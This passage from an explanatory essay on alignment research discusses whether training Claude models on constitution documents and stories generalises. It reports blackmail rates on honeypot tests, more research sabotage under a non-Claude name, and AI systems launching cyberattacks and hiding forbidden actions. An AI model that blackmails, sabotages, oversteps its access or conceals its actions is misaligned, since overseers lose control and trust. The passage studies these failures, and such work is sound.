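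The researchers trained a base model on these documents, and then on a modest set of general conversations so that it could act as an assistant. In one experiment, training on a large collection of these documents and many stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. These percentages are not comparable with those in the table, because the experiment used a different test score and a model that had not received Sonnet 4's full training.

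The documents clearly changed the model's conduct but did not make it reliable. In another experiment, training on over 300 million tokens of documents reduced the blackmail rate from more than 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added documents. A collection that large could include situations that teach something close to what the test measures, even though none of them describes blackmail. The model's improvement is therefore weaker evidence that it derived its conduct from general principles than the same improvement would be after reading the constitution once.

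Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The stories showed the thoughts behind the AI character's decisions, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers emphasised psychological skills such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

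Kutasov and colleagues had another reason to expect a description to help. If a model has a detailed picture of a character, fine-tuning it on some of the character's traits might bring out the others. They compare this to an effect in an earlier experiment, the auditing game. If they are right, the model learns from the description which traits go together, and from a few examples which character to adopt.

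That last step can fail. The reasoning has the same form as the kiwi argument: Claude acts in a certain way, this model is Claude, so this model acts in that way. A model could learn everything about Claude and still not apply it to itself. The researchers found signs of this problem when models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. The answers differed even in Claude Opus 4.5 and in models trained on high-quality responses that followed the constitution.

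In a version of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when the agent in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name shouldn't change whether sabotage is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that under another name the model is more likely to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continue it as science fiction often would. If so, the model is still following a general pattern, but one about how AIs behave in fiction.

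The researchers also checked whether the models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also tended to answer open-ended questions better and blackmail less often. But the models had trained on different mixtures and amounts of text, and more documents could improve recall and conduct separately, so the correlation doesn't show that a model used what it recalled. Later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, improved recall of the constitution but not the scores on open-ended questions.

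The researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first learned from documents about the constitution. The advantage from the documents and good examples lasted throughout the run, both on questions about the constitution and in a short automated audit.

### How often the training carries over

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months after these results on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, was less optimistic. It said that alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developers want, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

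The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of training and found that some carried over to new situations, while several did little outside the situations they covered. Anthropic had applied their methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so an assessment from December 2026 suggests that the methods improved generalisation but did not make it dependable.

Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents show that training has not prevented serious misconduct. On their own they are weak evidence about generalisation, because a model can also misbehave when other parts of its training rewarded the behaviour, or when it never learned the principle.

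Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour in the Claude 4 models used ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues took such conversations, added descriptions of software tools that were useless for the task, and varied the opening instructions, but kept the users' requests the same. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these versions improved conduct on the honeypots faster than training on the plain conversations did. They describe the effect as substantial in their introduction, but as small but significant in their detailed results.

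The model benefited from descriptions of useless tools, although a model that simply applied a principle against causing harm would gain little from them. This suggests that the model's good conduct depended partly on whether the situation looked like a chat. Similarly, the video generators that learned from moving shapes relied on colour, although colour has no effect on motion.

Some training carries over better to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for ways of reducing ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Each attempt trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in the search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These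 methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

These results show that even short training can affect behaviour beyond the tests used to develop it. But the agents worked on one problem at a time, so a method against deception was presumably tested on new examples of deception. Generalising to those is a smaller step than going from giving advice to resisting the temptation to blackmail. The agents also tried many methods, and the success of the best ones is weak evidence of how well a typical method generalises.

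### Following a reason or resembling an example

On the evidence so far, training probably strengthened a tendency that was broader than the examples but still depended on how a situation looked. Training on advice about a power grid reduced blackmail more efficiently than training on scenarios that closely resembled the test, which would be unexpected if the models only matched situations to similar examples. But the agent's name and the presence of useless tools also affected the models' behavior, which should not have happened if they consistently applied a principle.

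"Similar" is also too vague to decide the matter. Advising someone not to bypass oversight resembles refusing to bypass it oneself only if the learner represents both in terms of oversight. A model that sorts situations by their morally relevant features has already learned much of the principle. Measuring word overlap between training and test data would not detect this.

A better experiment would keep the examples fixed and change only the reasons. Two copies of a model could learn from identical examples in which an agent asks permission before permanently deleting a colleague's files. Before this, one copy would read documents explaining that the agent asks because the deletion cannot be undone, and the other would read that it asks because the files belong to someone else. Both reasons fit every example, but they imply different conduct in new cases.

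| New situation | If the reason is that the action cannot be undone | If the reason is that the property is someone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a colleague's file to a folder from which it can be restored | Go ahead | Ask first |
| Permanently deleting the agent's own notes | Ask first | Go ahead |
| Changing the colour of a colleague's calendar entries | Go ahead | Ask first |
| Publishing the agent's own work where it cannot be withdrawn | Ask first | Go ahead |

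Both copies would behave alike if the models relied only on similarity to the examples, but would differ as in the table if they applied the reasons. The last two rows matter most because they don't involve deleting or moving files. The documents would have to leave out all four situations and anything close to them, because otherwise a model could learn the answers directly.

A third copy should learn from the same examples without either explanation, to show which rule the model follows by default. Another check would be to put the explanation in the prompt of a copy without this training. If that copy also chose wrongly, the problem would be in applying the explanation, not in learning it from the documents.

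The researchers should run the test both with written reasoning and in a single pass. A model might act on a reason only after writing it down, so its conduct could change when it has to act quickly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, so a principle could also guide its actions without appearing in the text. The researchers could test more directly which reason the model used by changing the activations that represent ownership or permanence and checking whether the action changes accordingly.
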